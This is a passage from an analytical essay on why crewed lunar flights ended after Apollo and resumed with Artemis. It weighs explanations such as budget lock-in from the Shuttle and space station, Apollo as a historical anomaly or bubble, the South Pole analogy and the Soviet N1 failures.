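Predictions can be much worse. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate Challenger, found that some NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. The Artemis thresholds limit only the risk that NASA's analysts calculate, and those calculations can't include a failure that nobody has thought of.

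### The Artemis heat shield

NASA recently had to decide how much risk it would accept for a trip to the Moon. The Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight, in December 2022 with a damaged heat shield. The shield is supposed to char and wear down gradually, but chunks of the charred material had broken off in more than 100 places. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also reported melted bolts, as well as 24 faults in the capsule's power system that NASA traced to radiation.

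The heat shield was the most worrying problem because it has no backup, as Krishna (2026) points out in *Artemis II's last test*. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material, cracked it and pushed pieces off. The shield for Artemis II was already attached to its capsule and would let even less gas escape. NASA decided to use it anyway and bring the crew home on a different path through the atmosphere that would give the gas less time to build up.

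Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that some experts urged NASA not to put people on board. The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had flown on the first Shuttle mission after Columbia. He thought NASA didn't understand the cracking well enough to predict it. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer, told Scientific American that NASA had slightly changed how it made a material with a good record from the Apollo years, which introduced new risks.

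The crew landed safely on 10 April 2026. NASA (2026) reported that the shield had lost far less charred material than on Artemis I, in fewer and smaller pieces, and that this matched its ground tests. The safe landing alone is weak evidence that the decision was sensible, since a shield with a 1 in 10 chance of failing would still work nine times out of ten. The match with the ground tests is better evidence, because it suggests that NASA had understood the problem.

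Caution did slow the programme down. NASA had planned to fly Artemis II in late 2024, and the heat shield investigation was one of the main reasons for the delay. But after more than two years of work, the agency sent four people around the Moon behind a heat shield with a known flaw. Scientific American's *NASA says teams are 'go' for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* reports that officials at a press conference in March admitted that risks remained but said they were comfortable with launching.

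### The change to Artemis III

NASA was more cautious about the landing. Its independent safety panel raised concerns about the risks of the original Artemis III plan in its 2025 annual report, according to Starlust's *NASA's 2025 Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel report reveals critical 'risks'* (2026). On 27 February 2026, NASA changed the flight to a test near Earth.

The inspector general's report on the landers, which came out in March but predates the change, describes several dangers of landing. The ground near the Moon's south pole slopes by up to 20 degrees, but NASA requires the landers to cope with a tilt of only 8. Starship's crew would live about 35 metres up and depend on an outside lift, with no other way back in if it broke down. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* adds that NASA wasn't making sure pilots could control Starship by hand. According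 to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, NASA would have no way to rescue a stranded crew.

A test near Earth leaves most of these dangers in place. It lets astronauts try docking with the landers where they can get home in hours instead of days, but the terrain at the south pole will still be uneven and there will still be no rescue ship. NASA still aims to land in 2028, so if the schedule holds, the extra flight will add expense but no delay. The Apollo programme took a similar precaution in March 1969, when the crew of Apollo 9 tested the lunar module in Earth orbit four months before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon.

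## The view that the Shuttle and the space station crowded exploration out

The Columbia investigators found that NASA had been trying to do too much with too little money. Most of its human spaceflight money was going to the Shuttle and the space station, neither of which could take anyone to the Moon. On this view, the two programmes stopped exploration by using up the money, and the people whose jobs depended on them made them very hard to end. This is called lock-in, which is when past commitments, and the organisations that depend on them, make it too difficult to change course even when a better course exists.

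Logsdon calls the Shuttle and the station two very expensive "mortgages" on NASA's yearly budget. The agency had to fund them first and plan everything else around what was left. Unlike a mortgage, neither programme had a firm end date until 2004.

### How a programme becomes hard to end

Nixon approved the Shuttle without deciding where it should go. Logsdon quotes the historian Walter McDougall, who said that NASA chose the Moon first and then built what Apollo needed to get there, but reversed the order for the Shuttle, building a vehicle and then going wherever it could reach. Without a destination, there was no point at which anyone could say that the Shuttle had done its job. In October 1971 Alexander Flax, who led a panel of presidential science advisers, reported that most of its members doubted the programme could succeed without a long-term national commitment like the one behind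 Apollo. He added that planning something so large and risky under a fixed budget "does not bode well for the future".

NASA's centres and contractors then organised themselves around the Shuttle. Apollo had left the agency with large centres in Texas, Alabama and Florida, and with contractors that depended on their orders. All of them needed a new programme, and the Shuttle provided one. Neufeld adds that it promised aerospace jobs in California, which mattered to Nixon because he was thinking about the 1972 election.

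By 2009 the Shuttle program employed more than 12,500 people, only about 1,500 of them civil servants. The space station involved more than 100,000 people in 37 states, though that count presumably includes many who spent only part of their time on it. Both figures come from *Seeking a Human Spaceflight Program Worthy of a Great Nation*, the 2009 report of the Review of U.S. Human Spaceflight Plans Committee, which Norman Augustine led.

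Legislators had good reason to protect those jobs. NASA had learned from Apollo and the big military projects that spreading its spending across many states won votes in Congress, and Neufeld describes the result as a "self-perpetuating system" of engineering centres, contractors and politicians. It could continue without much public enthusiasm. In a 2023 poll he cites, only 12% of Americans called sending astronauts to the Moon a top priority for NASA. A senator from a state with no space industry therefore had little reason to fight over space spending, while a senator from Alabama had a lot to lose. Ending the Shuttle would put thousands of identifiable people out of work at once, and any jobs in a replacement programme would come years later and perhaps somewhere else.

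When the total budget is flat, planners fund the running costs of existing programmes first and share out what is left. Research on future vehicles is especially easy to cut because hardly anyone depends on it yet. The Augustine committee thought NASA had so few options for exploration in 2009 partly because the agency had neglected new technology for decades.

The Shuttle and the station also depended on each other. Neufeld writes that the Shuttle was hard to end as long as someone could find another use for it, and building a station in orbit gave it years of work. The station relied on the Shuttle to deliver its parts, supplies and crews. Limiting annual spending on the station didn't shorten the commitment. A 1993 plan for a redesigned station called Alpha limited construction spending to $2.1 billion a year. To stay within that limit, NASA put back the date for a permanent crew by three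 years, to 2003. It expected to spend $1.4 billion a year afterwards to operate the station.

### Moon and Mars on top, 1989

George H. W. Bush announced his plan for the Moon and Mars, the Space Exploration Initiative, on the twentieth anniversary of the Apollo 11 landing. According to Neufeld, NASA's administrator, the former Shuttle astronaut Richard Truly, at first couldn't see how the agency could take on such ambitious programmes in addition to its existing ones. But the president wanted the plan, so NASA spent three months working out how to do it.

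NASA's *Report of the 90-Day Study on Human Exploration* proposed the space station in the 1990s, then a permanent return to the Moon, then Mars. According to Spudis Lunar Resources' *Virtues of the 90-Day Study*, the planners assumed that the Shuttle would keep flying, that missions would leave from the station and that a new heavy rocket would use Shuttle technology. Every large part of the existing agency therefore had a place in the plan. Neufeld thinks NASA's engineers and managers couldn't imagine a different plan because the Shuttle and station programmes funded so many of their centres.

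NASA's *Cost Summary* (1989) gives the price of two versions of the plan, in 1991 dollars and up to the year 2025. This is the more expensive one:

| | Setting up the first base | Expanding and running it to 2025 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moon | $100 billion | $208 billion | $308 billion |
| Mars | $158 billion | $75 billion | $233 billion |
| Both | $258 billion | $283 billion | $541 billion |

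The cheaper version came to $471 billion. Both totals included reserves of about 55% to cover mistakes and changes of plan, but excluded the Shuttle and station, which NASA would go on paying for out of its ordinary budget. Over 35 years, $541 billion averages more than $15 billion a year, which was more than NASA's whole budget at the time. More than half of the money was for expanding and running the bases after NASA had set them up, so the agency was proposing to take on two new long-term expenses while still paying for the Shuttle and station.

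Congress gave the initiative no money in 1990. According to The Space Review, the price had hurt the initiative since the day of Bush's speech, when someone leaked an early NASA cost estimate to Congress and the press.

The plan's size looks like a result of lock-in, since planners who were free to drop the Shuttle or the station would at least have considered it. People outside NASA did suggest alternatives. One scheme, which used inflatable spacecraft, was rumoured to cost less than a tenth as much, though nobody tested that claim. The *Augustine Report* (1990), from the Advisory Committee on the Future of the US Space Program, listed an "alleged institutional resistance to new ideas and change" among the complaints people were making about the civil space programme.

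But a cheaper plan might have failed too. The space policy analyst John Pike told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the problem had been "a rationale for spending that kind of money" rather than the hardware. The Cold War, which had provided the best-known rationale, was ending. Lock-in therefore explains well why NASA's plan was so expensive, but it is less convincing as the reason Congress turned the plan down.

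### Constellation and the Augustine committee

In 2004 George W. Bush proposed that NASA finish the space station, retire the Shuttle in 2010, stop running the station about five years later, and use the money to return to the Moon by 2020. Neufeld writes that Bush asked for only $1 billion in new money over five years, and that another $10 billion was to come from existing NASA programmes. The plan is about the closest thing there is to an experiment on whether the Shuttle and station crowded exploration out. If their running costs kept people in orbit, ending both programmes should have let people go farther.

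The programme that followed was called Constellation. Michael Griffin, who took over NASA in 2005, chose two rockets based on Shuttle technology, Ares I for crews and the much larger Ares V for the lunar lander. Congress had encouraged this with a 2005 law telling NASA to reuse as much of the Shuttle's equipment and facilities as it could. The schedule soon began to slip, and the date for the first crewed flight moved from 2012 to 2015. Constellation's planners had counted on about $10 billion a year in the long run, but by 2009 the White House was projecting about $7 billion.

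President Barack Obama's administration gave Augustine's committee, the Review of U.S. Human Spaceflight Plans Committee, 90 days to review all of this. The committee concluded that NASA was continuing "the perilous practice of pursuing goals that do not match allocated resources". It expected Ares I to be ready between 2017 and 2019. NASA planned to bring the station down in early 2016, so the rocket would have been ready too late to take anyone there. Under the existing budget, the committee didn't expect Ares V until the late 2020s, and thought NASA couldn't afford a lander until well into the 2030s, if ever.

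It also found that retiring the Shuttle would save much less than people assumed, freeing only about $1.6 billion of its yearly $3 billion for developing something new. The Shuttle's budget covered nearly 90% of the cost of running the launch centre in Florida, the engine test stands in Mississippi, a mission control centre in Houston and the fuel-tank factory in Louisiana. If NASA kept those places open, the next programme, Constellation, would have to cover those costs, and about $400 million a year of them wasn't yet in its budget.

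The station was even harder to give up. Governments had spent 25 years planning and assembling it, and under Bush's schedule they would have had only five years of full use. Other countries had invested heavily in it and wanted to continue. Bringing it down safely would cost at least $2 billion. The committee thought the station would be better value if NASA kept it until 2020, and it is still flying.

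### Subtracting the Shuttle and the station

For each of three years, the table subtracts the cost of the Shuttle and station from NASA's budget and compares the remainder with the expected cost of a lunar programme. The budget figures for 1996 are from NASA's request to Congress, and those for 2010 and 2019 are from the Augustine committee or calculated from its numbers. For example, keeping the station from 2016 to 2020 added $14 billion to the committee's total for Constellation, which suggests that the station would cost about $2.8 billion a year.

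| Year | Human spaceflight budget | Shuttle | Station | Left over | Yearly cost of a lunar programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | $5.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.5 billion | about $9 billion (Moon base in the 1989 plan) |
| 2010 | about $10 billion | about $3 billion | about $2.8 billion | about $4 billion | about $10 billion (Constellation's original assumption) |
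| 2019, as forecast in 2009 | about $9 billion | none | none | about $9 billion | over $16 billion (Constellation in its most expensive year) |

Between 1996 and 2010, NASA began charging more of its staff and building costs to individual programmes, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

The crowding-out view is almost literally true of 1996. After paying for the Shuttle and the station, NASA had half a billion dollars left for crewed spaceflight, most of it for preparing the Shuttle's cargo and working with Russia. Even a programme as modest as Artemis would have cost roughly $3 billion a year in 1996 money, which NASA couldn't have afforded without giving up the Shuttle or the station.

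By 2010, with the Shuttle and the space station both still running, NASA had about $4 billion left over, and it was already spending most of that on Ares I and Orion. Adjusted for inflation, the $4 billion is close to average spending on Artemis. It was enough for a slow lunar programme, but not for the one NASA was trying to build.

The forecast for 2019 suggests that running costs alone were not the obstacle. The Shuttle and the station would both have ended by then, but Constellation would still have needed about $7 billion more than the whole human spaceflight budget. The committee also designed two programmes to fit the existing budget, one that ended the station in 2016 and one that kept it until 2020, and neither could land anyone on the Moon in the following two decades. The two programmes used different rockets, so the comparison isn't exact, but dropping the station clearly wasn't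 enough to make a landing affordable in that time.

Lock-in could still be part of the reason Constellation cost so much, since it inherited the Shuttle's facilities and many of its contractors. Neufeld also blames the contracts. NASA paid the companies' costs plus a fee, so they faced little or no penalty for running late and over budget. Nobody has worked out how much cheaper Constellation would have been without the Shuttle's facilities and contractors.

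The committee's forecasts may also have been too pessimistic. It assumed that costs would grow as they had on earlier NASA projects, so it added an average of 51% to the development cost of anything at an early stage of design. NASA now hopes to land a crew on the Moon in 2028 with the station still in orbit, years earlier than the committee thought possible on the existing budget. If NASA succeeds, one reason will be that it bought the landers at fixed prices from companies that are also spending their own money.

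### Congress orders a rocket

Obama cancelled Constellation in early 2010, when the Shuttle was about to retire and thousands of people were about to lose their jobs. The companies and centres that had worked on both programmes protested, and Neil Armstrong and other Apollo astronauts told Congress that the country had lost its way. The administration gave in first on Orion. Then, as Neufeld describes it, senators including Richard Shelby of Alabama and Bill Nelson of Florida worked with the big contractors, and more discreetly with NASA's centres, to force the White House to accept a heavy rocket that was essentially a redesigned Ares V. This rocket became the SLS, which critics called the Senate Launch System.

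The committee had described the choice a few months earlier. NASA could base its heavy rocket on those that companies were already building for the military, which might be cheaper to develop and fly. But NASA would then lose much of its own ability to build and launch rockets, and would need a major reorganisation. A rocket closely based on the Shuttle would keep more of the workforce together and cost less to develop than Ares V, but more to fly. Congress chose the Shuttle-based rocket, which avoided layoffs in the short run but made every launch expensive.

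The SLS had no destination when Congress ordered it, just as the Shuttle had none in 1972. NASA's official aim became a trip to an asteroid, but Orion was too small for a journey of several months. The agency then proposed using a robot to bring a small asteroid near the Moon, where astronauts could visit it. Few people found the plan inspiring. Meanwhile, Congress cut the budget for private crew flights to the station. The cuts delayed those flights, so NASA had to keep buying seats from Russia. It spent about $4 billion on them in all, according to The New Atlantis' *The Long Delay Is Nearly Over*.

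The critic of Apollo's legacy argues in The New Atlantis that the SLS and Orion took money from technologies that exploration needs, such as storing propellant in space, and that crews could go to the Moon on several smaller rockets instead. He also complains that the Alabama centre behind the SLS hadn't successfully designed a rocket since the 1970s, but the SLS has now worked on both of its flights. The committee disagreed with him about small rockets because it thought a mission became too unreliable if it depended on more than three critical launches, although refuelling in orbit would reduce the size of rocket required. Congress may have ordered a heavy rocket to save jobs, but there was a respectable engineering case for one.

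### What lock-in can't explain

The Shuttle came too late to have ended Apollo, so lock-in can explain only why people stayed in low Earth orbit. Apollo also had centres, contractors and members of Congress behind it, and it is unclear why this kind of support would keep the Shuttle flying for thirty years but fail to save Apollo in 1970.

The establishment that Apollo had created probably needed work, but not necessarily work on the Moon. Neufeld calls the Shuttle a "lifeline" for it. Legislators and contractors could keep money flowing to Alabama and Texas, but they had much less influence over where the astronauts went, which depended on what presidents would support and how much they would spend.

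Money saved on the Shuttle also might not have stayed with NASA, let alone gone to exploration. Given the cuts that Nixon's officials were planning in 1971, cancelling the Shuttle might well have ended American human spaceflight altogether. And before the Shuttle retired, Constellation's expected funding had fallen by about $3 billion a year.

The Shuttle and station crowded out exploration only because NASA's total budget was more or less fixed. With the extra $3 billion a year that the Augustine committee thought necessary, roughly $10 for each American, NASA could have kept the station until 2020 and still returned people to the Moon by the mid-2020s. Lock-in explains how NASA divided its money, but the total was limited because space has been a low priority since 1970.

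The slow return to exploration after 2011 is weaker evidence against this view than it seems, because ending the Shuttle released only about half its budget, the station continued, and new vehicles take years to develop under a flat budget. Neufeld thinks that retiring the Shuttle and completing the station eventually made room for a deep-space programme, which seems right.

The New Atlantis argues almost the opposite, that the problem after the Shuttle years began was too much change. New presidents kept overturning their predecessors' plans until 2021, when Joe Biden kept Donald Trump's Artemis programme. This is partly right, but the presidents mostly changed the destination. Orion began under George W. Bush as part of a plan for the Moon, survived the cancellation of Constellation, was officially meant for an asteroid mission for several years, and was then assigned to the Moon again.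 Presidents can change NASA's goal simply by announcing a new one, but they need the agreement of people who would lose by it to close one of the agency's centres.

### How lock-in helped Artemis

In December 2023 Neufeld argued that the support that once kept NASA in low Earth orbit would keep Artemis going, at least into the 2030s. Neither the public nor Congress wanted a much larger space budget, but nobody in power wanted to end human spaceflight. NASA's centres and contractors would therefore keep receiving roughly the same money, which they were now using to build vehicles for the Moon.

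Neufeld points out that Artemis grew out of NASA's need to find a use for the SLS and Orion, not out of a grand presidential announcement. NASA began planning a small station near the Moon, and Europe, Canada and Japan joined in. It kept a landing in its plans in case money became available, and under Trump the landing became the main goal. In Neufeld's phrase, what remained of Constellation became a lunar programme again "through the rear door". Artemis had its support first, whereas both Bushes announced a destination and then failed to find enough support for it.

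The money already spent also helped Artemis survive. By 2021 NASA had put billions into the programme and its first test flight was close, so cancelling it would have been politically disastrous, according to The New Atlantis. Foreign partners also had hardware in the programme by then.

Whether this kind of support helps exploration therefore depends largely on what the vehicles can do. Defending the Shuttle meant keeping astronauts in low Earth orbit, because it couldn't go anywhere else. The SLS and Orion are far too expensive for routine trips to a space station, so anyone who wants to keep building them needs a more distant destination, and the Moon is the nearest. But the same support could hold exploration back again. If Starship or another cheap rocket proves able to carry crews to the Moon, the states and companies that build the SLS will still have strong reasons to keep it flying,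 and NASA could afford only a few trips on it at its present price.

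## The view that Apollo was the exception and its end needs no special cause

In 1961 nobody had an ordinary reason to send a crew to the Moon, or an ordinary budget that could have paid for it. Some historians and economists therefore think that the 1960s need explaining, rather than the end of Apollo. On this view, governments after 1972 went back to doing roughly what they would have done without a race. By contrast, the explanations so far assume that people would have kept going to the Moon if nothing had stopped them.

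Eugene Cernan, who commanded Apollo 17, held a similar view. "We did it way too early," he said in 2007, according to *In His Own Words*. In Popular Science's *In 1999, Eugene Cernan knew we’d make it to Mars*, he recalled that the United States had 16 minutes of experience in space when Kennedy set the goal. He said it was as if the president had taken a decade from the twenty-first century and put it in the 1960s and 1970s. Astronomy's *How does Artemis compare to Apollo?* attributes the later landings to inertia and spare hardware.

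### A long history of patrons

In *The Long Space Age* (2017), Alexander MacDonald, then an economist at NASA, counts telescopes as space exploration. His history therefore starts in colonial times, and for most of it the money was private. In slides for a talk on the book, MacDonald (2018) lists 40 American observatories and endowments from 1820 to 1940, for which private donors provided 96.6% of the money.

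MacDonald compares old costs with new ones by taking each project's share of the economy at the time and converting it to the same share of the 2015 economy. The Lick Observatory in California cost $700,000 in 1876, which becomes $1.5 billion. James Lick, who had been the richest man in the state, left the money on condition that he be buried under the telescope. The estimate depends heavily on the method, since adjusting for workers' pay instead gives only $188 million for the same observatory.

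Adding up his list by decade, using shares of the economy, gives these totals:

| Decade | Spending on observatories, 2015 equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| 1840s | $2.1 billion |
| 1850s | $1.0 billion |
| 1860s | $0.2 billion |
| 1870s | $2.2 billion |
| 1880s | $0.8 billion |
| 1890s | $0.6 billion |
| 1900s | $0.2 billion |
| 1910s | $0.8 billion |
| 1920s | $1.4 billion |

Spending on observatories fell by about 90% between the 1840s and the 1860s, then rose tenfold, mostly because of the Lick Observatory. MacDonald concludes that space exploration has always had booms and lulls. According to a 2017 review of his book *The Long Space Age* in The Space Review, he thinks space enthusiasts worry too much about having lost Apollo's momentum.

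By the same method, Apollo cost $440 billion, or about 45 times as much as everything on the list. MacDonald calls it an anomaly, and his figures support that. They also suggest that private patrons alone wouldn't have reached the Moon for a very long time. The wealthy Guggenheim family backed the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard in the 1930s, but when one of his rockets climbed 2.3 kilometres, they only encouraged him to go higher on the same budget. The German army, by contrast, responded to Wernher von Braun's early tests with enough money to found a large rocket centre.

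In an earlier lecture, also called *The Long Space Age*, MacDonald (2014) describes how the private group behind Project Harvest Moon hoped to fly on hardware from the cancelled Apollo missions. In 1972 Olin Teague, a senior congressman, introduced a resolution asking NASA to donate the hardware, but the expedition never flew.

MacDonald thinks that much of the money for space has come from people who wanted to send a signal, which means doing something costly to show others what you can do. In a review of *The Long Space Age*, Salter (2017) explains that smaller countries in the Cold War wanted to ally with the stronger superpower but couldn't easily tell which one that was. A successful space programme was good evidence of strength, because a weak country could neither afford nor fake one. Nineteenth-century cities did something similar on a smaller scale. In the 1840s the citizens of Cincinnati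 paid for the third-largest telescope of its kind in the world but provided no money for research with it.

Signalling may also explain why astronauts kept flying in low Earth orbit. MacDonald quotes the economist Thorstein Veblen, who wrote in 1899 that people find it much harder to cut back on spending they are used to than to increase it. Once the United States had astronauts, giving them up would have sent a bad signal. According to a NASA official, Nixon said in 1972 that the country would have to build the Shuttle even if it was a poor investment, because "space flight was here to stay". In 1984 Ronald Reagan could look ambitious by promising a space station for only $8 billion. Bill Clinton used the same station to show that he was willing to work with Russia, and had NASA redesign it to show that he could save money.

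This is plausible, but signalling now explains both rivalry with Russia and friendship with it, and it's hard to think of a space policy it couldn't explain. We can check one of MacDonald's claims, that a first achievement sends a stronger signal than a repeat. But for five decades governments paid for repeated trips to orbit and passed up every first that lay farther away, such as flying a crew around Mars. The signal from those firsts can't have been worth the extra cost to them, so the theory is incomplete without the argument about money.

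### Apollo as a bubble

Didier Sornette, who studies financial crashes, thinks Apollo resembled a stock-market bubble. In *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) he defines a bubble in human affairs as a time when excessive public or political expectations lead to over-enthusiasm and unreasonable investment. He doesn't mean the word as an insult, as *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) makes clear. He argues that people usually avoid large risks, so some of the biggest advances happen when they are too excited to be careful. He finds the state of space exploration since the first landing "quite disappointing and depressing".

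Gisler and Sornette (2008) apply the idea to Apollo in *Bubbles in Society*. They argue that a small group of politicians and engineers started the enthusiasm, which then reinforced itself because people found it easier to support a Moon landing once powerful figures had endorsed it. Apollo's yearly funding rose from $160 million in 1962 to almost $3 billion in 1966, then fell to $1.7 billion by 1970. People also took extraordinary personal risks. John Stapp, who studied the effects of sudden deceleration for the Air Force, broke bones and permanently damaged his eyesight riding a rocket sled that stopped violently.

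Some of this evidence is weak. Large construction projects usually need the most money in the middle, and in 1962 Kennedy's budget director forecast a similar rise and fall in spending. Stapp began his research in 1947, so Kennedy's Moon program can't have inspired it. Gisler and Sornette also quote Shuttle astronauts who felt much the same about danger as their predecessors, which suggests that the willingness to take risks outlasted the bubble. They describe 66% of the public as positive in 1965, but that includes everyone who didn't ask for a cut.

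The best evidence against this view is what people expected at the time. In 1969, many expected permanent stations on the Moon and Mars by the end of the century. Logsdon notes that NASA had also built the Saturn V and its launch facilities in the belief that the rocket would fly often and for many years. People wouldn't have planned this way if they had thought Apollo was a brief exception.

But the people who approved the money seem to have had more modest expectations. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wrote in April 1961 that major achievements in space added to national prestige even if their scientific, commercial or military value was "marginal or economically unjustified". He expected little except prestige and could still see a reason to pay, which fits signalling better than a bubble, in which investors overestimate their returns.

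The assets built during a bubble also don't normally sit idle after it bursts. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, another of Sornette's examples, ruined many investors, but the trains kept running because passengers bought tickets. Even if enthusiasm explains why the government built so much for Apollo, the lack of paying customers does more to explain why nobody went on using it.

### A passing mood

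In *No Requiem for the Space Age* (2014), the historian Matthew Tribbe links Apollo to Americans' postwar confidence in science, experts and planning, and argues that this confidence was already fading when astronauts reached the Moon. Many people had begun to doubt that technology meant progress and were looking for something more spiritual. A 2014 review of the book in The Space Review describes some of his evidence, including Norman Mailer's struggle to find a meaning in Apollo and the complaint that astronauts had made the Moon seem bland and grey. A year after Apollo 11, the New York Times asked 15 people in St. Louis to name the first man on the Moon, and 14 couldn't.

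NASA's leaders noticed the change. In a speech to graduating students in 1970, Thomas Paine contrasted "Squareland", where faith in reason had put men on the Moon, with "Potland", where people preferred mystical visions. Maciag (2015) recounts the speech in *Splashing Down with Modernity* and praises Tribbe's research into how ideas changed. Tribbe also draws on films and songs, and mentions the zombie film *Night of the Living Dead* on his first page, but Maciag finds the films and songs less convincing because they could mean many things.

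A reader who commented on Maciag's review asked whether the government had cut other science as heavily as it cut NASA. It hadn't, since NASA's share of federal research spending fell steeply after 1967. Nixon signed a law expanding cancer research in December 1971, two weeks before he approved the Shuttle. If Americans had lost faith in science generally, cancer research should have suffered too. Perhaps they had lost patience only with science that didn't seem to help them, but that explanation is close to the claim that the Moon offered no return.

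The timing also fits poorly, because NASA's budget peaked in 1966 and the change in outlook that Tribbe describes came mostly in the late 1960s and early 1970s. That change may have made the cuts easier to defend, but it probably didn't start them.

### The South Pole

Roald Amundsen's Norwegian party reached the South Pole on 14 December 1911. Robert Falcon Scott's British party arrived on 17 January 1912, and all five men died on the way back. Nobody stood there again for 44 years and nine months, until a US Navy plane landed on 31 October 1956. Within weeks Americans were building a permanent station, and people have lived at the Pole ever since.

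The race to the South Pole closely resembled Apollo. In both, rivals raced to a place where there was nothing to sell, and people lost interest once somebody had won. *Can the heroic age of Antarctic exploration help...?* (2012), a programme presented by Kevin Fong, points out that both efforts had imperial and geopolitical motives. People returned to the Pole when they had a much easier way to get there and a new reason to go. Planes could make in hours the round trip that had taken Amundsen's party 99 days, and governments wanted research stations for the International Geophysical Year of 1957 and 1958. The Cold War was another reason, since the Soviet Union had wanted the same site.

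The comparison fits the return to the Moon less well. Artemis II flew around the Moon without landing, so it is more like Richard Byrd's flight over the Pole in 1929, less than 18 years after Scott reached it. If we count only crewed landings, the Moon's gap is still open and will last at least 55 years. Better transport also doesn't explain the return, because the Artemis II crew flew on a single-use rocket that cost billions of dollars. Starship might one day be the equivalent of the Navy's plane.

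The two gaps also began differently. After 1912 anyone with a ship, dogs and enough courage could have repeated Amundsen's journey, but after Apollo the United States closed the factories and broke up the teams. The example of the Pole shows that people may leave a place alone for decades simply because they have no reason to return, but it doesn't show how much longer they stay away if they also lose the means. Two world wars and a depression also diverted governments' attention between 1912 and 1956.

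While the Pole stayed empty, whalers worked around Antarctica's edges and governments claimed territory there, much like crewed flight continuing in low Earth orbit after Apollo. But whaling made money, which crewed flight in orbit never did, so the comparison doesn't explain why the Shuttle flew.

*From the South Pole to the Moon* (Smith and Johnson, 1968) drew parallels before anyone had landed on the Moon, so writers didn't choose the Pole only because the gaps turned out to be similar. Still, one historical parallel isn't enough to say how long a gap should last, because the gaps after other firsts vary widely. People reached the deepest point in the ocean in 1960 and didn't go back until 2012. Climbers returned to the top of Everest three years after the first ascent, and hundreds now reach it every year because many people want to climb it themselves and can find the money.

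### What would count against it

Calling Apollo an exception makes the long gap after it unsurprising, but it would make a gap of 20 or 100 years equally unsurprising. Whenever people went back, someone could say that ordinary motives had finally become strong enough. The claim that Apollo came decades early needs an independent estimate of when the Moon landing would otherwise have happened.

NASA was already planning a flight around the Moon before Kennedy took office, and its ten-year plan of 1959 put a landing some time after 1970. Nobody had agreed to pay for a landing, and Eisenhower was doubtful about sending people into space at all. But NASA might have landed people in the 1980s or 1990s if it had spent its ordinary budget on a slow programme like Artemis. So Apollo may have come ten or twenty years early, which would leave much of the gap that followed unexplained.

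Something that begins in unusual circumstances can also last. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in a wartime emergency, yet the United States went on making nuclear weapons for decades after the war. Crewed flight in low orbit began in the same race as Apollo and never stopped for good. To explain why it survived and Apollo didn't, we have to go back to what each cost and who still wanted it.

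The view may also appeal to people because it is comforting. An article in The Space Review treats the belief that humans will return when they are fully ready as a way of easing disappointment. The view could still be true, but this is a reason to ask what would change a believer's mind.

A realistic, costed plan from the 1970s or 1980s for landing people on the Moon within NASA's normal budget would be good evidence against this view, especially if a president had come close to approving it. That would mean the gap depended on a choice that could easily have gone the other way. The plan NASA offered Nixon in 1969 doesn't qualify, because it would have needed far more money than he was willing to spend.

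## How timing, other countries and the return to the Moon test the explanations

All six explanations should be tested against the evidence, not only the view that Apollo was an exception. If one is right, certain things should have happened between 1966 and 2026. The table compares those expectations with what happened.

| Explanation | Why Apollo ended | Why nothing replaced it for 53 years | Why flights resumed |
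| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The race was won | Interest should fall after July 1969. It did, but the cuts began in 1966. | Nobody should go until a new rival appears. This fits. | The rival should come before the programme. NASA began Orion and the SLS first. |
| It cost too much | Another landing should have become too expensive. It had become fairly cheap. | A lunar programme should not fit NASA's budget. Fast ones didn't, but a slow one might have. | Costs should fall first. They did for the programme, but an expensive rocket made the trip. |
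| It earned nothing | The flights should end when the government loses interest. They did. | No company should take over. None did. | Someone should find a way to make money. Nobody had. |
| Accidents | The decisions should follow a disaster. Most came before Apollo 13. | Leaders should avoid distant missions after 1986 and 2003. Two presidents proposed them. | NASA should wait until the danger is low. It flew with a known heat shield flaw. |
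| Lock-in | The Shuttle came too late to matter. | Exploration should wait for the Shuttle and station to end. The Shuttle ended, but the station didn't. | The old workforce should get new vehicles to build. It did. |
| Apollo was an exception | Spending should return to normal. It did. | There should be a gap, but of no particular length. | People should return on an ordinary budget. They did. |

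All six explanations look better than they should when tested against the United States, because people worked them out after seeing what happened there. Other countries provide a fairer test. Two of them, the Soviet Union and China, have built hardware to land their own people on the Moon.

### The Soviet Union

Like the United States, the Soviet Union built a Moon rocket, abandoned it and kept its crews in low Earth orbit. But it had no congressional districts to protect, and when it abandoned the rocket in 1974, it had no shuttle and the Challenger disaster had not yet happened.

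The two programmes did influence each other. Day and Siddiqi, in *Moon in the Crosshairs*, point out that in 1961 the CIA didn't know whether the Soviet Union was trying to reach the Moon. They think Kennedy was responding to a perception that America was weak. The Soviet government did not commit itself to a landing until 3 August 1964, in a decree that Siddiqi (2004) describes as an answer to Apollo. Khrushchev had liked the idea when Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, presented it to him the year before. According to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*, he became less keen when he heard it would cost the equivalent of $40 billion.

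Chertok (2011), in *Rockets and People*, gives an insider's account of what followed. Boris Chertok was one of Korolev's deputies, and the programme depended on their design bureau's giant rocket, the N1. It had 30 engines in its first stage, where the Saturn V had five. The engineers decided not to fire the complete stage on the ground before flying it, which Siddiqi calls a critical lapse of judgement in his introduction to the memoir. All four launches failed, none of them with a crew on board:

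- On 21 February 1969 a fire broke out among the engines, and the rocket crashed.
- On 3 July 1969, 17 days before Apollo 11 landed, the second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad.
- In June 1971 the third rolled out of control and lasted 51 seconds.
- On 23 November 1972 the fourth reached about 40 kilometres. Then some of its engines shut down as planned, and the sudden change in pressure burst the fuel lines.

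Even a working N1 would have allowed only a very basic landing, because it could lift about 95 tonnes into orbit, much less than the Saturn V. One cosmonaut would have landed alone, with 15 to 20 seconds to hover while he chose a spot. Chertok complained at the time that Apollo crews had two minutes. The cosmonaut would also have had to spacewalk between the two spacecraft.

### Losing the race

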